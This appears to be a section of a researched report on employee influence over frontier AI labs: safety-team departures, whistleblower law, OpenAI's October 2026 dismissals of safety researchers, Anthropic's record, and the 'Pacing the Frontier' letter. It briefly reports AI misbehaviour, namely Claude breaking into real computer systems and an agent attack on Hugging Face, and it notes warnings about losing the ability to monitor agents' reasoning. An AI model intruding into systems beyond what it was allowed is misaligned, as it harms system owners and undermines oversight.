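OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, but the original announcement covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year after that, the promised amount would have fallen to 10% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after four. Even so, Fortune's sources said that OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests and never delivered what it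 had promised. A promise of resources is easier to check than a promise to stop, but only if someone outside the team's chain of command checks it.

Kokotajlo estimated in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* that about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained by August. He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman went to Anthropic, so both stayed in the field.

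Leaving OpenAI could be expensive because its exit agreements threatened to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise within days. Kokotajlo kept his shares. The resignations had a much slower effect on the company's research priorities.

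In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six stayed anonymous. The Hill quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism about risk, support open criticism, provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and protect people who go public when other channels fail.

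California later wrote part of this into law. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law does not clearly protect staff who take the same concern to an independent evaluator.

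### The dismissals of October 2026

That gap mattered when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was examining the attack from outside the company.

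Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any company secrets.

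OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" they published, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers already worked with outside safety groups.

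Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because a company that investigates its own security failures has to protect sensitive details, and an employee can be both a sincere critic and careless with secrets. But the way OpenAI handled the dismissals is a problem even if its account is true. If Korbak's description is accurate, nobody told him which conversation had broken the rules, so his former colleagues cannot know which conversations are safe. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three warned OpenAI's oversight bodies in a letter that their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. An independent person could review such cases and publish whether the rule was clear without revealing the secret.

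In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors in November. The public attention may have helped, although OpenAI had already said it was finalising such contracts.

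### How Anthropic does on the same tests

Anthropic has the better record on accepting delay. Staff warnings delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by nearly a week in 2025, and in 2026 the company moved researchers away from capability work and let them return only after they had met set criteria. It also appears to tolerate alarming public statements. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported his concern and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. A month later, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* still described Hubinger as head of alignment.

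Coxon had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). NDTV reported that he gave up unvested shares by leaving. His warning carried weight because he had done capability work himself and because others with relevant experience supported it. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

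After Coxon resigned, Altman told staff that he was open to slowing OpenAI's pace, according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The timing suggests that the resignation influenced at least when they spoke. But Amodei says that faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind, and KJZZ reports that the attack also contributed to Coxon's decision to resign, so Amodei and Coxon may have been reacting to the same event.

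Anthropic has admitted several lapses on the other two tests. In 2024 it acknowledged that some severance agreements had banned criticism of the company, and said it would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns. Under its safety policy, it now promises not to use such terms to silence people, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally trained models on their written reasoning, and that Claude had broken into real computer systems. According to Anadolu Agency, the intrusions dated back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose them until 30 July, after OpenAI's attack had become public. By Edmondson's reasoning, the disclosures are a good sign, but the delay is a bad one, because either nobody noticed the intrusions for months or someone did and the public was not told.

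Anthropic's governance gives staff no formal power to stop work. Neither its Long-Term Benefit Trust nor its co-founders answer to employees, so a researcher worried about safety has to persuade the chief executive, Dario Amodei. This may work well at present because he shares many of these worries, but it would fail if he or a successor did not.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts reviewed 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very capable AI. They worked mainly from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from very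 capable AI.

The index is useful for comparing companies' written policies, including their rules for whistleblowers, but less so for judging culture, because a published policy doesn't show what happens to the person who uses it. OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish its full whistleblowing policy, and a year later three of its safety researchers accused it of retaliation. The grades also predate every incident of 2026. The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 call for a pause.

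### Two open letters

The letter that the institute published in March 2023 and the one that employees published in July 2026 are often treated as steps in the same campaign, but they asked for different things:

| | "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (2023) | "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Tens of thousands of people, mostly outside the leading companies | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch |
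| Who was to act | AI companies, or governments if the companies refused | The US government |
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Immediate cost to a company | Six months of frontier training | None |
| Companies' response | None paused | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

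In April 2023 Altman said that the first letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a concession to the signers.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" called on Washington to help develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signature list saved on launch day, counts 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Almost a quarter stayed anonymous, even though their own chief executives supported the letter or soon would.

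The letter's wording attracted people with very different views. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* collects their comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". According to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball of OpenAI said that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than the current one.

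Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the letter played down the danger. He compared it to a warning from engineers who think a bridge may collapse but begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. Zvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter text would have had fewer and less senior signers. But the vagueness also makes it hard to tell from the signatures what the signers would do if their own employer refused to slow down.

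They were also a small minority. The researcher Andrew Trask compared the list with LinkedIn's employee numbers on launch day:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares understate support among researchers, because the totals include sales and office staff and because many senior scientists signed. Still, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

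### What followed the 2026 letter

Both companies that endorsed the letter had their own reasons for doing so. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had already discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. Anthropic pointed out that its research had called for similar tools a month earlier. So the letter is weak evidence that employees can get a company to do something its leaders don't want to do.

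The letter's clearest effect was on language. Amodei's three-step plan in September took the name "pacing the frontier" from the letter and linked to it. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the signers' warning when he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to demand that they pause AI development. He reminded them of their companies' written promises to stop if the danger became too great. None of the three agreed to a general pause.

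No delay is known to be linked to the letter. OpenAI attributed its summer pauses to the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's test results, and Anthropic attributed its postponed run to the state of its safety and security work. The letter may still have made these decisions easier, because an executive who slows down is less likely to face a revolt if over a thousand people in the industry have said that slowing down may be necessary. But nobody has published evidence that the letter had this effect.

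### What gives staff power and what limits it

Staff have changed company policy before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, and in February 2025 the company dropped the promise. Capability work is much more central to an AI company's business, so a similar protest against it would meet far more resistance.

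Protest also spreads more easily when people know what others think. Early in 2026, after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US military, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as writing that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Researchers who want to slow down also don't know where their colleagues stand, and those who believe they are alone are likely to stay quiet or to resign individually, as OpenAI's safety staff did in 2024.

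Employees' financial stakes discourage them from protesting or leaving. Before Anthropic's listing, people expected a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, at which a hundred-thousandth of the company would be worth $15 million. An employee with such a stake gains from fast growth and may lose unvested shares by leaving. The listing could weaken these incentives over time, because staff can sell listed shares once any restrictions end, and someone who has made a fortune can afford to quit.

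Many employees who expect disaster also believe they are helping to prevent it. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Kokotajlo says that senior people at the companies see themselves as the good side and think things would be worse if they stopped. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, yet he works there and signed the letter. His position is coherent if Anthropic reduces that risk. His case also shows that a high estimate of the danger does not by itself lead people to withhold their work.

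Hiring and departures make this more pronounced. People who think nobody should build frontier AI rarely apply to do so, and those who lose faith in their employer tend to leave, so they can't take part in any later staff vote or petition. Anthropic is a partial exception because it attracts people who worry about AI, which may be why the share of its staff who signed the letter was about three times OpenAI's. But many of them chose Anthropic because they accept its argument that a careful company should stay at the frontier.

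Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rejects that argument. He thinks it is no longer rational for anyone to do capability research at a frontier company. He argues that the danger is now high enough to justify stopping even if no one else does, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. Zvi did not yet agree in August but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

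Irving is right that one person's decision to stop can lead others to stop, as the 2023 revolt showed when signatures for Altman accumulated in a single day. But those employees had a job offer from Microsoft, expected to keep most of their wealth and wanted to go on doing the same work. People who stop capability work for safety's sake have none of these advantages, and neither did the few physicists who refused weapons work. Researchers could reduce the risk of acting alone by signing a pledge that takes effect only once a set number of colleagues have signed. "Pacing the Frontier" included no such pledge, so the signers' employers could endorse the letter without worrying that staff would stop work.
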